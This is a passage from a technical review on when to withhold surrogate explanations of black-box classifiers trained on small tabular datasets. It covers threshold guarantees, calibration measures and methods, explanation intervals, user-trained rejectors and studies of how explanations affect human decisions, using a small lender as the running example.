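These methods work much better with more data. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the exact binomial bound to an image classifier, using about 5,000 calibration images. The classifier answered 78% of cases, and the bound guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that its error rate on those cases was at most 1%.

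### Choosing the threshold on the same records

The numbers above apply when the lender fixes one threshold in advance. In practice, the lender will want to try several and keep the best, which makes a false guarantee more likely.

Suppose the withholding score is unrelated to whether an explanation is bad, and 20% of explanations are bad at every threshold. The lender sorts its 50 calibration records by score and tries thresholds that would show explanations for 14, 22, 30, 37, 44 and 50 of them. At each threshold, it tests whether the failure rate is below 20%, at 95% confidence. Each test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing, but the chance that at least one does is about 12%. Trying several scores would raise that chance further.

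Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat this as a problem of testing many hypotheses, one per threshold. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the allowed error by the number of thresholds. With $G$ thresholds, a total allowed error of $\delta$ and a target failure rate of $\alpha$, the lender needs at least

$$m=\left\lceil\frac{\log(G/\delta)}{-\log(1-\alpha)}\right\rceil$$

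shown explanations without a failure. For a 5% target at 95% confidence, this is 59 with one threshold, 94 with six and 117 with twenty. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep $G$ small by searching as one would in a dictionary, halving the range each time, so they would test only six thresholds on 50 records.

In another correction, the lender orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration results, then tests each one at the full 5% level and stops at the first that fails. The 5% doesn't have to be divided among the thresholds, because a bad threshold can be certified only if the first bad one in the order passes, and that test wrongly passes at most 5% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues found this method much more effective than Bonferroni. It also works when tightening the threshold raises the failure rate, as in the earlier ten-case example.

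Testing thresholds in the natural order, from strictest to loosest, can fail when there are few records. For a 10% target, a threshold that shows fewer than 29 explanations can't pass even if all of them are good, so a procedure that starts with such a threshold stops at its first step. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) therefore starts at a looser threshold, which shows enough explanations to allow a few failures. He chooses this threshold by simulation before looking at the calibration data.

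Balaji tested this on language models' answers to school mathematics problems, with 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. The target error rate was three quarters of each model's usual rate. With the Bonferroni correction, only 10% of calibration draws produced a usable threshold. The ordered tests raised this to 28% and increased the average answer rate from 5% to 16%, but most draws still produced no usable threshold.

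The lender could also choose a threshold on half of the calibration records and test only that one on the other half. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses such a split to avoid the correction. With 50 records, splitting looks worse than correcting. If the threshold shows 70% of explanations and none fails, the test half contains about 17 of them, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 16%. A Bonferroni correction for six thresholds, using all 35 explanations shown across the 50 records, gives a limit of 13%.

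A valid procedure can also be misleading when it rarely produces a threshold. The guarantee limits how often the procedure issues a false certificate, and returning no threshold counts as a success. In one of Balaji's simulations, with 78 calibration cases and a strict target, the Bonferroni version issued a certificate in 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. The error rates in those wrong cases were usually only slightly above the target. Even so, a lender should estimate in advance how often its procedure would issue a certificate. If that rate is below the allowed probability of a false certificate, the guarantee would hold even if every certificate issued were wrong.

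### Expected calibration error in small samples

Some methods give each explanation a probability of being good, and the lender will want to know whether those probabilities are right. Expected calibration error is the usual measure, but in small samples it comes out above zero even when the probabilities are right. This is because it adds up the absolute gaps between predicted and observed rates, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.

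Suppose 50 explanations each have a 0.7 chance of being good, and their stated confidences are so close to 0.7 that the true calibration error is practically zero. If the lender sorts them into ten bins of five, the measured error still averages 0.17. It averages 0.11 with five bins and 0.07 with two. Even with 1,000 explanations in ten bins, it averages 0.04. A method with a measured error of 0.10 on 50 explanations may therefore be perfectly calibrated.

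Using very few bins causes the opposite problem. Suppose half of the explanations have a stated confidence of 0.6 and are good 80% of the time, while the other half have a stated confidence of 0.8 and are good 60% of the time. The true error is 0.2, but in a single bin the two errors cancel almost completely. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that the bias can go in either direction and is worst for well-calibrated models. The best number of bins grows with the sample, but it also depends on the true calibration curve, which is unknown.

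This can lead a lender to choose the wrong method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three ways of correcting the probabilities of ten image classifiers. The best method according to the standard measure was also the best according to a more careful estimate for only three classifiers. With their alternative measure, the two matched for seven. That measure puts equal numbers of cases in each bin and adds bins as long as the observed frequencies keep rising with confidence.

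It is also possible to subtract the expected noise. For squared errors, the usual correction to a bin with $n_b$ cases and an observed frequency of $y$ is

$$(\text{confidence}-y)^2-\frac{y(1-y)}{n_b-1}.$$

If five of ten explanations with confidence 0.7 are good, the squared gap is 0.04, or 0.012 after correcting for bias. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found that this correction helps most when there are many bins or few records. The corrected value is still noisy, though, and can be negative. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends the correction for formal tests, because tests using the uncorrected measure reject well-calibrated models too often.

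### Averages, groups and single applicants

Even a large calibration set guarantees coverage only on average across the population. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* describes a population in which 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another. If the intervals always contain the truth for the larger group and never for the smaller one, coverage is exactly 90%. Likewise, if 5% of shown explanations fail, all of those failures could involve one kind of applicant.

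Van der Laan and Alaa (2024) explain in *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* that a useful guarantee for every individual is impossible without further assumptions. A combination of income, debts and credit history may occur only once in the data, so the data can't rule out that the applicant who has it is an exception. A method that allowed for every possible exception would produce intervals too wide to use.

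Guarantees for groups are possible, but each group needs its own records. If the lender's calibration set includes five self-employed applicants and all five explanations are good, the failure rate for self-employed applicants could still be 45%. A standard 90% conformal limit needs at least nine records from the group; with fewer, the limit is infinite.

Van der Laan and Alaa offer a compromise in which coverage holds among people who get the same prediction. This avoids dividing the data by every feature and suits a lender that acts on the prediction alone. But two applicants with the same predicted risk may have very different records, and a surrogate may explain one of them well and the other badly.

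All these guarantees also assume that future applicants resemble past ones. When Balaji applied thresholds from the mathematics problems to other kinds of questions, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 comparisons where the new questions were harder, and in none of the 27 where they were easier. A lender that calibrates before a recession should likewise expect its error rate to exceed the target once the recession begins.

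### Getting more from few records

Cross-fitting lets the lender use more of its records for calibration. The lender could divide the 250 records outside the test set into five groups and train five black boxes, leaving out a different group each time. Every record then gets a score from a black box that didn't train on it, which gives 250 calibration cases instead of 50. But these scores come from five black boxes, and the lender will use a sixth, trained on all 250 records. The scores are also not independent, because the five black boxes share most of their training data.

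The binomial limits therefore no longer hold exactly. Zwart reuses calibration records, leaving out one at a time, but only for planning, and requires separate records for any guarantee. Balaji uses cross-fitting more cautiously, to place the candidate thresholds. This leaves the calibration set untouched, so the guarantee still holds. This seems the better use of cross-fitting for a table of 300 records, although it doesn't supply the 59 cases needed for a 5% target.

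A simpler calibrator needs fewer records to turn scores into probabilities. Venn-Abers intervals rely on a flexible rising curve that can overfit small samples, which widens the intervals. For calibrators that sort scores into bins, *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (van der Laan and Alaa, 2025) gives a squared calibration error that scales roughly as $K\log(n/K)/n$ for $K$ bins and $n$ records. At 50 records, going from two bins to ten multiplies this by 2.5.

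A logistic curve has only two parameters, so 50 records can estimate it fairly well. But it assumes a particular shape. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) warn in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* that it can make overconfident scores worse and distort scores that were already calibrated. They describe a three-parameter alternative, beta calibration, that can correct overconfidence or leave calibrated scores unchanged. With so few records, the lender would struggle to check which shape is right.

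A prior adds information from outside the table. Suppose the lender has used a similar black box before and found 2 bad explanations among 40. If it gives those 40 the same weight as new ones, 20 more without a failure bring the 95% upper limit down to about 10%, compared with 14% from the 20 alone. Two thirds of that evidence comes from the old black box, so the limit is only as reliable as the assumption that the two are alike. Van der Laan and Alaa's point estimate uses a milder prior, which steadies the estimate by pulling uncertain predictions toward the average outcome but adds no guarantee. If 30% of applicants default, an interval from 0 to 0.20 gives an estimate of 0.14 instead of the midpoint of 0.10.

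For explanations, the best remedy is often to collect more applications. Judging an explanation against the black box doesn't require repayment outcomes, so the lender can use rejected applicants and applicants whose loans are not yet due. With 20 applications a week and an answer rate of 70%, it would take nine weeks to collect the 117 shown explanations needed to compare twenty thresholds. Every explanation shown at the chosen threshold would still have to be good.

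## How well calibrated the estimates are on small tabular datasets

A withholding rule can rely on the black box's stated probability, as rules like Chow's do, or on the explanation's stated uncertainty, as a rule based on BayesLIME's intervals would. These need separate tests, because a well-calibrated black box can still have explanations whose intervals are far too narrow. Researchers have often tested the calibration of black-box probabilities, sometimes on small tabular datasets, but have hardly tested that of explanation uncertainty.

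### Correcting the black box's probabilities

*Classifier Calibration at Scale*, from January 2026, compares five ways to correct a black box's probabilities. It tests them on 21 kinds of classifier trained on 30 yes-or-no tasks, using held-out records to make the corrections. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the scores and outcomes. Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never falls, and Venn-Abers prediction does this twice. The other two methods are beta calibration and a newer method called Pearsonify.

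The main measure was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Venn-Abers prediction reduced it by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Isotonic regression raised it slightly and Pearsonify raised it a lot. Even the better methods often failed to reduce log loss. Beta calibration did so in 67% of cases and Platt scaling in 50%. Beta calibration improved the Brier score in 57.5% of cases, more often than any other method.

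The average gains probably came largely from weak models. Naive Bayes and nearest neighbors tended to do worse than a constant prediction, so they had a lot of room to improve. Strong models such as CatBoost and TabICL rarely benefited. One possible reason is that setting aside records for calibration leaves fewer for training.

This drawback should be greatest on small tables, but the comparison can't show whether it is, because all of its tables have at least 500 records and it doesn't break down the calibration results by table size.

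### Random forests on 130 to 768 records

In *Random Forest Calibration*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025) tested random forests on 30 datasets and published the results for each one. Sixteen of the datasets have fewer than 1,000 records, although two of these have identical results and are probably the same data. Each run used a tenth of the records for calibration and another tenth for testing, so a dataset of 145 records had only 14 or 15 for calibration.

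Averaging their results separately for small and large tables shows a clear difference (lower is better, and the probable duplicate counts once):

| Random forest | Brier score, 15 tables with 130–768 records | Brier score, 14 tables with over 1,000 records | Log loss, 15 small tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, no calibration | 0.103 | 0.076 | 0.36 |
| Platt scaling | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.35 |
| Beta calibration | 0.113 | 0.076 | 0.59 |
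| Venn-Abers | 0.116 | 0.077 | 0.38 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.118 | 0.077 | 1.61 |

Calibration made almost no difference on average on the large tables, but all four methods worsened the average Brier score on the small ones. Calibration beat the tuned forest in only one of 60 comparisons (four methods on 15 tables), which was Platt scaling on the Sonar data.

Isotonic regression did especially badly by log loss. On the table with 145 records, it scored 3.95, compared with 0.50 for the tuned forest. With so few calibration records, the fitted curve often starts at exactly 0 and ends at exactly 1. For example, if the four lowest-scoring applicants in a lender's calibration set all repaid, everyone with a similar score gets a default probability of 0. If one of those people then defaults, the loss is very large. A Venn-Abers predictor avoids this because its merged estimate is never exactly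 0 or 1.

Expected calibration error gives a different ranking, with Venn-Abers prediction first among the ten methods and forests tested. Shaker and Hüllermeier advise caution about this measure. They used 20 bins, which is a lot for the small tables, and the measure favors methods that give many people the same probability, as Venn-Abers prediction tends to do.

They advise tuning the forest or adding trees instead of calibrating it. Tree depth matters most. A shallow tree puts very different records in the same leaf, while a deep one leaves too few in each leaf to estimate a frequency. In a small worked example, the expected squared error, summed over both classes, is 0.50 with no split, 0.38 with one split and 0.75 if the tree keeps splitting until every leaf is pure. Adding trees is simpler than tuning and worked about as well. An untuned forest with 500 trees had an average Brier score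 of 0.101 on the small tables.

Adding more trees doesn't always improve calibration. In simulations with 1,000 records and few features, untuned forests gave probabilities that were too extreme when the classes overlapped heavily, even with 500 trees. Calibration and tuning both helped in these cases. Shaker and Hüllermeier consider such heavy overlap rare in practice, but credit data may be an exception, since applicants with very similar records can have different outcomes.

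As with cross-fitting, a lender can calibrate a random forest on every record outside its test set without holding any back from training. Each tree trains on a random resample that leaves out about a third of the records, so the trees trained without a given record can supply its calibration score. Using these scores instead of a separate calibration set significantly improved both the Brier score and log loss for five of the six calibration methods tested, including all four in the table. The scores would be somewhat noisier than the forest's real predictions, because each comes from only about a third of the trees.

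### TabPFN and Gaussian processes

TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on artificial tables. The user gives it a table and new cases, and it returns a probability distribution for each case without further training. This could suit a lender with few records. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, TabPFN version 2 was among the best of the 21 classifiers by log loss, and beta calibration improved its average rank.

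In *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) compared version 2.5 with Gaussian processes on much smaller tables, with 40 to 1,600 training records. Gaussian processes are an older method that starts from assumptions about how smoothly the output varies and updates them with data. The researchers drew 20 training sets for each setting and tested the models on thousands of other records. All the tasks were to predict a number rather than a yes-or-no outcome.

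They judged the 95% intervals by an interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ and a true value $y$, it is

$$S=(U-L)+40\,\max(L-y,\,0)+40\,\max(y-U,\,0).$$

Missing by 0.01 therefore raises the score as much as making the interval 0.4 wider. A lower score is better, but it doesn't directly show whether the intervals are calibrated, and Johnson and colleagues don't report how often the intervals contained the true value. If the errors are normally distributed and the intervals are calibrated, the average penalty is about 19% of the average width. A much higher percentage suggests that the intervals are too narrow, and a much lower one that they are too wide.

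| Task | Training records | Gaussian process: width + penalty | TabPFN: width + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckling formula, low noise | 40 | 0.04 + 1.52 | 0.66 + 0.00 |
| | 160 | 0.03 + 0.03 | 0.15 + 0.00 |
| Elevators benchmark | 180 | 1.29 + 0.77 | 1.27 + 0.32 |
| | 720 | 1.25 + 0.41 | 1.03 + 0.30 |
| Pumadyn benchmark | 320 | 0.76 + 0.21 | 0.95 + 0.25 |
| | 1,280 | 0.87 + 0.09 | 0.91 + 0.23 |

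With 40 records of the buckling data, the Gaussian process predicted more accurately than TabPFN but was severely overconfident, while TabPFN's intervals were wide enough to be safe. With 160 records, the Gaussian process had the better score. On the two real benchmarks, TabPFN's penalty was about 25% to 30% of its interval width at every sample size, so its intervals were probably a little too narrow. The Gaussian process's penalty ranged from 59% of its interval width on the smallest Elevators sample to 10% on the largest Pumadyn sample.

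The Gaussian process scored better than TabPFN in 17 of 28 simulated settings with ten records per input feature, but TabPFN scored better in most of them with forty. Changing the Gaussian process's smoothness assumption greatly improved its results on two of the functions, but a lender with 300 records can't easily tell which assumptions suit its data. The results don't show whether TabPFN's default probabilities would be calibrated on so few records.

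### Miscalibration on the explainer's own queries

All of these tests used unaltered records, but LIME and SHAP mostly query the black box on altered ones. Decker and colleagues measured calibration on such records. They trained two kinds of neural network on ten tabular datasets, replaced some of each record's features with average values, and compared the networks' probabilities with the real outcomes. The calibration error tended to grow with the share of features replaced.

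"When to Withhold a Simple Model's Explanation" measures calibration error as the log loss that miscalibration adds. On a credit dataset, this error reached 0.48 for one of the networks at the worst level of replacement, equivalent to giving a probability of 89% to events that happen half the time.

They also prove that such errors distort global explanations, which describe which features matter over all inputs. Let $S$ be a set of features and $f_S$ the black box's output when it sees only those features and the explainer replaces the rest. The value $v(S)$ is how much the log loss falls compared with replacing every feature. It equals

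$$v(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y\,\|\,f_\emptyset)+I(f_S;Y)-\mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

The first term measures the gap between the overall outcome rate and the prediction when every feature is replaced. The second is the mutual information between the output and the true outcome, and the third is the calibration error.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants have high utilization and default 50% of the time, while the others default 10% of the time. With every feature replaced, the black box correctly predicts the overall rate of 30%, so the first term is zero. The information in utilization is 0.102. But when the black box is given only utilization, it predicts 80% for the first group and 10% for the second. Its calibration error is 0.112, so $v(S)$ is −0.010. Utilization therefore appears slightly worse than useless, although it strongly predicts default.

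For the explanation of a single case, the theory gives only an upper limit on the harm. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average squared difference between the actual explanation and the one from a perfectly calibrated model is at most

$$2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max}+\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)},$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_{\max}$ is the worst calibration error over all feature sets. At 95% confidence, the second term alone is 4.9. SHAP values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their average squared difference can't exceed 4 in any case. The limit therefore rules out nothing, even for a perfectly calibrated model. It is plausible that miscalibration leads to wrong reasons on a denial notice, but this theorem doesn't establish it.

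The proposed remedy, ReCalX, extends temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities. With two classes and $T=2$, a probability of 0.90 (log-odds 2.2) becomes 0.75 (log-odds 1.1). ReCalX groups inputs by the share of features replaced and fits a separate $T$ for each group. Whenever the explainer queries the black box, ReCalX applies the matching $T$, which never changes the most probable class.

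Decker and colleagues fitted the temperatures on 200 validation records, with ten altered copies of each record per range. ReCalX reduced the worst calibration error by 7% to 92% across eight combinations of dataset and network. On the credit data, the error fell from 0.48 to 0.05. An error of 0.05 is like predicting a 66% chance of events that happen half the time. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted only on unaltered records, increased the worst error in seven of the eight combinations.

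There is also some evidence that the explanations improved. On an electricity price dataset, the loss rose by 24% when the network was retrained without the three features ranked highest before ReCalX, and by 33% when it was retrained without the three ranked highest after ReCalX, so the top features after ReCalX were more important. With ReCalX, LIME and KernelSHAP explanations also changed less when the input changed slightly, but the published comparison covers only images.

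A lender should be cautious about using ReCalX for denial notices. A denial notice has to describe the model that made the decision, but a ReCalX explanation describes corrected probabilities, and the correction varies with the number of features replaced. The explanation is still useful for finding which features predict default. ReCalX may also need more records than a small lender has. The experiments used 200 validation records, which would be two thirds of a 300-record table, and measured calibration on at least 5,000 other records, so they don't cover black boxes trained on small tables.

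### Intervals around an explanation

BayesLIME's intervals usually contain the coefficient that LIME would give with many more perturbations, but that coefficient can misrepresent the black box. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test by simulating a black box with a known formula and checking whether the intervals contained its true slope at the input.

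They also assumed that nobody could query the black box, so the explainer had only a fixed list of inputs and outputs. A lender can query its own model, but if it wants to use only realistic applicants, it is in much the same position. Their method works as follows:

1. Find the $m$ listed inputs closest to the one being explained.
2. Draw a random share of them, such as 90%, and fit a polynomial to the black box's outputs.
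3. Record the polynomial's slope for each feature at the input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the slopes.

This is a form of the bootstrap, a standard technique that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The simulated black box was

$$\sin(a x_1)\,\cos(b x_2)\,\tan\left(\frac{1}{1+(x_1-x_2)^2}\right),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ range from −5 to 5, and $a$ and $b$ are categories with values 1, 2 or 3. The main test used 2,000 inputs. Ahn and colleagues varied the size of the neighborhood from 32 to 256 inputs and the degree of the polynomial from 1 to 4. For each setting, they measured the average width of the intervals and how often they contained the true slope for $x_1$.

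Ahn and colleagues compared the bootstrap with the usual regression intervals and with a version of BayesLIME adapted to use polynomials and the fixed list. Coverage for both alternatives stalled at about 80%. Beyond that point, widening the regression intervals added little coverage, and BayesLIME did better only with impractically wide intervals. Coverage for the bootstrap kept rising as its intervals widened. One reason is that bootstrap intervals don't have to be centered on the estimate, which helps when the polynomial fits poorly. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to BayesLIME, whose design assumes unlimited queries.

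The bootstrap therefore makes better use of a given width, but that doesn't make it calibrated. Ahn and colleagues decline to compare its coverage with the stated 95% because the polynomial may have the wrong shape. A user can choose settings that give a certain width, but can't find out how often intervals of that width contain the truth without already knowing it.

Interval width can also be a misleading score for deciding when to withhold an explanation. Their paper uses a sine wave to explain why. For example, suppose the black box is $\sin x$ and we explain it at $x=0$, where the true slope is 1. A straight line through 32 evenly spread neighbors, covering a quarter of a wave on each side, has a slope of 0.77, with a standard 95% interval of ±0.03. With 128 neighbors, covering a full wave on each side, the slope is −0.08, also ±0.03. The second explanation is much worse and has the wrong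 sign, but a threshold on width would treat the two alike.

Wide neighborhoods are hard to avoid in a small table. The simulations used at least 1,000 inputs, but in a table of 300 records, a neighborhood of 64 would contain more than a fifth of them. Ahn and colleagues also applied the method to German Credit, which has 1,000 records and about 20 features, using 40 neighbors and a quadratic formula. If the formula includes interactions, as their algorithm specifies, eight features alone would require 45 coefficients, more than the number of neighbors. They report the widths of their intervals on this dataset, but coverage can't be measured because the true values are unknown for real data.

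### Drawing small tables from a large one

None of the studies reviewed here compares a withholding rule's stated failure rate with its actual one on tables of 100 to 1,000 records. The diabetes test by Madaan and colleagues comes close, but its rule had no stated failure rate. Mikriukov and colleagues tested individual cases only on their larger tables, not on Ecoli, where the signal was weak. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) proposes using uncertainty to filter explanations of models trained on a small number of simulator runs. Unlike someone running a simulator, though, a lender can't generate more records on request and has to wait for applicants.

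A fairly simple experiment would settle the question. Take a large table, such as the census data with 48,842 records, and treat small samples from it as if each were all the data a lender had:

1. Decide what counts as a bad explanation. For example, the surrogate's main reason might not be the feature whose correction changes the black box's output most.
2. Draw 200 samples of 100 records, 200 of 300 and 200 of 1,000.
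3. On each sample, carry out every step as a lender would. Train and tune the black box, calibrate it, fit the surrogates, choose the threshold and write down the promised failure rate.
4. Without changing anything, explain 2,000 of the remaining records and count the bad explanations among those shown.

If the threshold from each sample keeps the failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence, about 10 of the 200 samples of each size should give a threshold that fails to do so. Seventeen or more would cast serious doubt on the guarantee, since that would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Samples that produce no usable threshold should be counted separately.

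The experiment must retrain the black box on every sample to show how the whole procedure performs with so little data. It should also compare each withholding score with two simpler rules, one that withholds explanations at random and one that withholds them when the prediction is close to 0.5. A score that does no better than the second rule provides no benefit over using the black box's own confidence.

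The computing time is manageable. The design requires 1.2 million explanations, which would take one computer about 37 hours at the 0.11 seconds per explanation that LIME took in Chugh and colleagues' COMPAS test. Training and checking the reasons would take additional time. Johnson and colleagues have already used a similar design for predictions.

A small sample from a large table may still be easier to work with than a table that was small to begin with. A hospital's records of a rare disease, for example, may have more features than patients and very few bad outcomes. The experiment should therefore use several large tables, including some with rare outcomes and many features.

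## Whether withholding serves the people who need the explanation

The scores discussed so far come from the surrogate, the black box or its training data. An explanation could score well on all of them and still seem confusing or wrong to its reader. *Learning to Reject Low-Quality Explanations via User Feedback* (Stradiotti, Pesenti and colleagues, 2025) argues that users should decide what counts as a bad explanation, because measures such as faithfulness and stability often disagree with people's judgments.

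### A rejector trained on ratings

Their method, ULER (User-centric Low-quality Explanation Rejector), adds a model called a rejector. It reads only the explanation's list of feature weights, $z$, and gives it a quality score $r(z)$. The system then outputs

$$m(x)=\begin{cases}\text{nothing} & \text{if } r(z)<\tau\\ (f(x),\,z) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f(x)$ is the black box's prediction and $\tau$ is a threshold. High scores are good, the reverse of a withholding score. When ULER rejects an explanation, it also withholds the prediction and leaves the decision to a person.

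To train the rejector, experts rate each explanation as good or bad and mark any weights they think are wrong. Ratings are expensive, so ULER makes several altered copies of each rated explanation:

$$z'\sim\mathcal{N}(z,\ \epsilon\, s\,\Sigma).$$

Here $\Sigma$ holds each feature's usual spread, $\epsilon$ sets the amount of noise, and $s$ is 1 for the weights to alter and 0 for the rest. ULER alters only the weights that the experts accepted if the explanation is bad, and only those they marked wrong if it is good. Suppose a loan officer rates an explanation as bad because it gives utilization almost no weight. ULER makes copies with the same utilization weight and slightly different weights for delinquency and inquiries. The officer's complaint still applies to the copies, so they count as bad too.

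A simple classifier then learns to tell good explanations from bad ones. The user can set the threshold to reject as many cases as the staff can handle, or to match the share of bad explanations in the training data.

Stradiotti and colleagues first tested ULER on eight tabular datasets with simulated human ratings, which they based on whether each explanation agreed with one from another model. They measured AUROC, the probability that the rejector ranks a random bad explanation below a random good one, which is 0.5 for guessing. ULER scored between 0.75 and 0.93. Rejectors that used the explanation did better than those that used prediction confidence or how unusual the input was, partly because the simulated ratings were themselves computed from the explanations.

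The test with people was much harder. A model estimated the probability that a football shot would score, using five features such as distance to goal, and KernelSHAP explained its predictions for 1,050 shots. Five football fans rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on how well it matched their own view of the prediction, and an average below 3 counted as bad. ULER's AUROC for detecting bad explanations was 0.63, compared with 0.51 for the best alternative, so it was better than guessing but made many mistakes.

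A later version of the method, called REX, had an AUROC of 0.64 on the same task, compared with 0.46 for prediction confidence and 0.39 for input novelty. An AUROC below 0.5 means rejecting explanations by that score tended to remove the ones people liked. Perhaps unusual shots are easy to explain. A shot from the halfway line is rare, but everyone can see why it will probably miss.

The published scores probably make every method look better than it is, because the researchers removed explanations on which the raters disagreed strongly. In the later version, this left 718 of the 1,050. The raters didn't agree well enough about the rest, nearly a third of the explanations, to say whether those explanations were good or bad.

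### Unstable and unconvincing explanations

The poor results for prediction confidence are compatible with Mikriukov and colleagues' finding that uncertainty predicts unstable explanations, because the two studies measured different failures. Mikriukov and colleagues asked whether an explanation would change if the input changed slightly, while Stradiotti and colleagues asked whether people agreed with it. Experts can dislike a stable explanation if the black box consistently relies on something odd. When a black box has too little data, its explanation may look sensible but change with a small change in the input.

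Stradiotti and colleagues give the example of an AI that correctly advises a doctor to take no further action on a skin lesion. Its explanation cites the lesion's size, which the doctor considers irrelevant, so the doctor distrusts the advice and orders unnecessary examinations. The black box might be confident and have plenty of data for this case, so a score based on its uncertainty would not flag the explanation for withholding.

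REX is designed to catch both kinds of failure by combining ratings with measures of faithfulness and stability. On sleep data, with a black box trained on only 100 records, REX had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for faithfulness alone and 0.57 for stability alone. The researchers simulated the human judgments in this test too.

### When people dislike an accurate explanation

A rejector that learns which explanations users dislike could hide real flaws in the black box. For example, in REX's tests on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, the simulated user considered an explanation plausible only if it gave no weight to race or sex. A rejector trained on those judgments learns to withhold the explanations that reveal a discriminatory model.

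One reply is that the system withholds the prediction too. If the black box relies on race, the rejected case goes to a person and the biased prediction never takes effect. Stradiotti and colleagues also suggest using the rejector's ratings to correct biased models. This reply answers the objection well if someone reviews the rejected explanations. It doesn't work for a lender that hides the explanation but still uses the prediction, because the discrimination would continue and be harder to find.

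The reply also doesn't cover explanations that pass. ULER doesn't check them against the black box, so a surrogate that wrongly gives race no weight would get a good score. An auditor who saw only the explanations that passed could conclude that the black box doesn't use race.

User ratings may also be least informative for bad explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs of data over time. A colored overlay marked the part of each graph the AI had supposedly used, and the researchers varied how much of the overlay was correct. Participants' later survey ratings were related to their prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. The participants had no knowledge of the subject, whereas a loan officer might spot a wrong reason. But a lender should check whether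 officers give lower ratings to explanations with known errors before it trains a rejector on those ratings.

### What explanations do for decisions

Most experiments compare people who see an explanation with every prediction to people who see only predictions. They therefore test the effect of withholding all explanations, and they usually find that decisions are about as accurate without them.

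*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested more than 1,500 people working with AI systems about as accurate as they were. No type of explanation led to significantly better decisions than showing the AI's confidence. Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly canceled out. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that explanations made people follow the AI more often, largely on its wrong predictions, and didn't make people more accurate.

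In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have been right much more often if they had copied its answers.

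Medical studies have found small gains or none. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) of 79.9% with AI predictions and 82.7% with explanations added. With the explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an earlier study, found no significant gain from explanations among 116 clinicians. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy was 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with explanations, not a significant difference.

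Explanations can help more when the task is hard for people. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers on difficult mazes, probably because checking a marked route is easier than finding one. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed an experiment on spotting deceptive text, which people did badly without help. All three kinds of explanation improved their decisions, so withholding every explanation would have left these people worse off.

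The argument for selective withholding is that bad explanations in particular do harm. Baer and colleagues summarize three experiments in which people identified birds, classified architectural styles or solved logic puzzles. Clearly wrong explanations made people less accurate in all three. In the architecture experiment, these explanations also made people worse at the task later, when working without the AI.

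Small errors may matter much less. Baer and colleagues tested explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. People predicted the AI's behavior less well with explanations that were 70% correct than with fully correct ones, but they did no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. If the same holds for tabular data, a lender might gain little by withholding explanations that are only slightly wrong. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted the AI well, so an explanation that should be shown may still not help its reader.

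Explanations can only help or harm people who read them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants did not read every explanation in detail, contrary to the study's initial assumption. How closely they looked depended on how surprising the AI's suggestion was.

### Experiments that withheld help selectively

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing selective withholding. Participants chose between two sets of exercises for a fictional person, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong on 6 of 21 questions. For each question, the system could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or both on request. The researchers used data from 142 earlier participants to learn which kind of help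 led to the most correct answers in each situation. The resulting policy mostly gave no help when the AI was wrong and a recommendation with an explanation when it was right.

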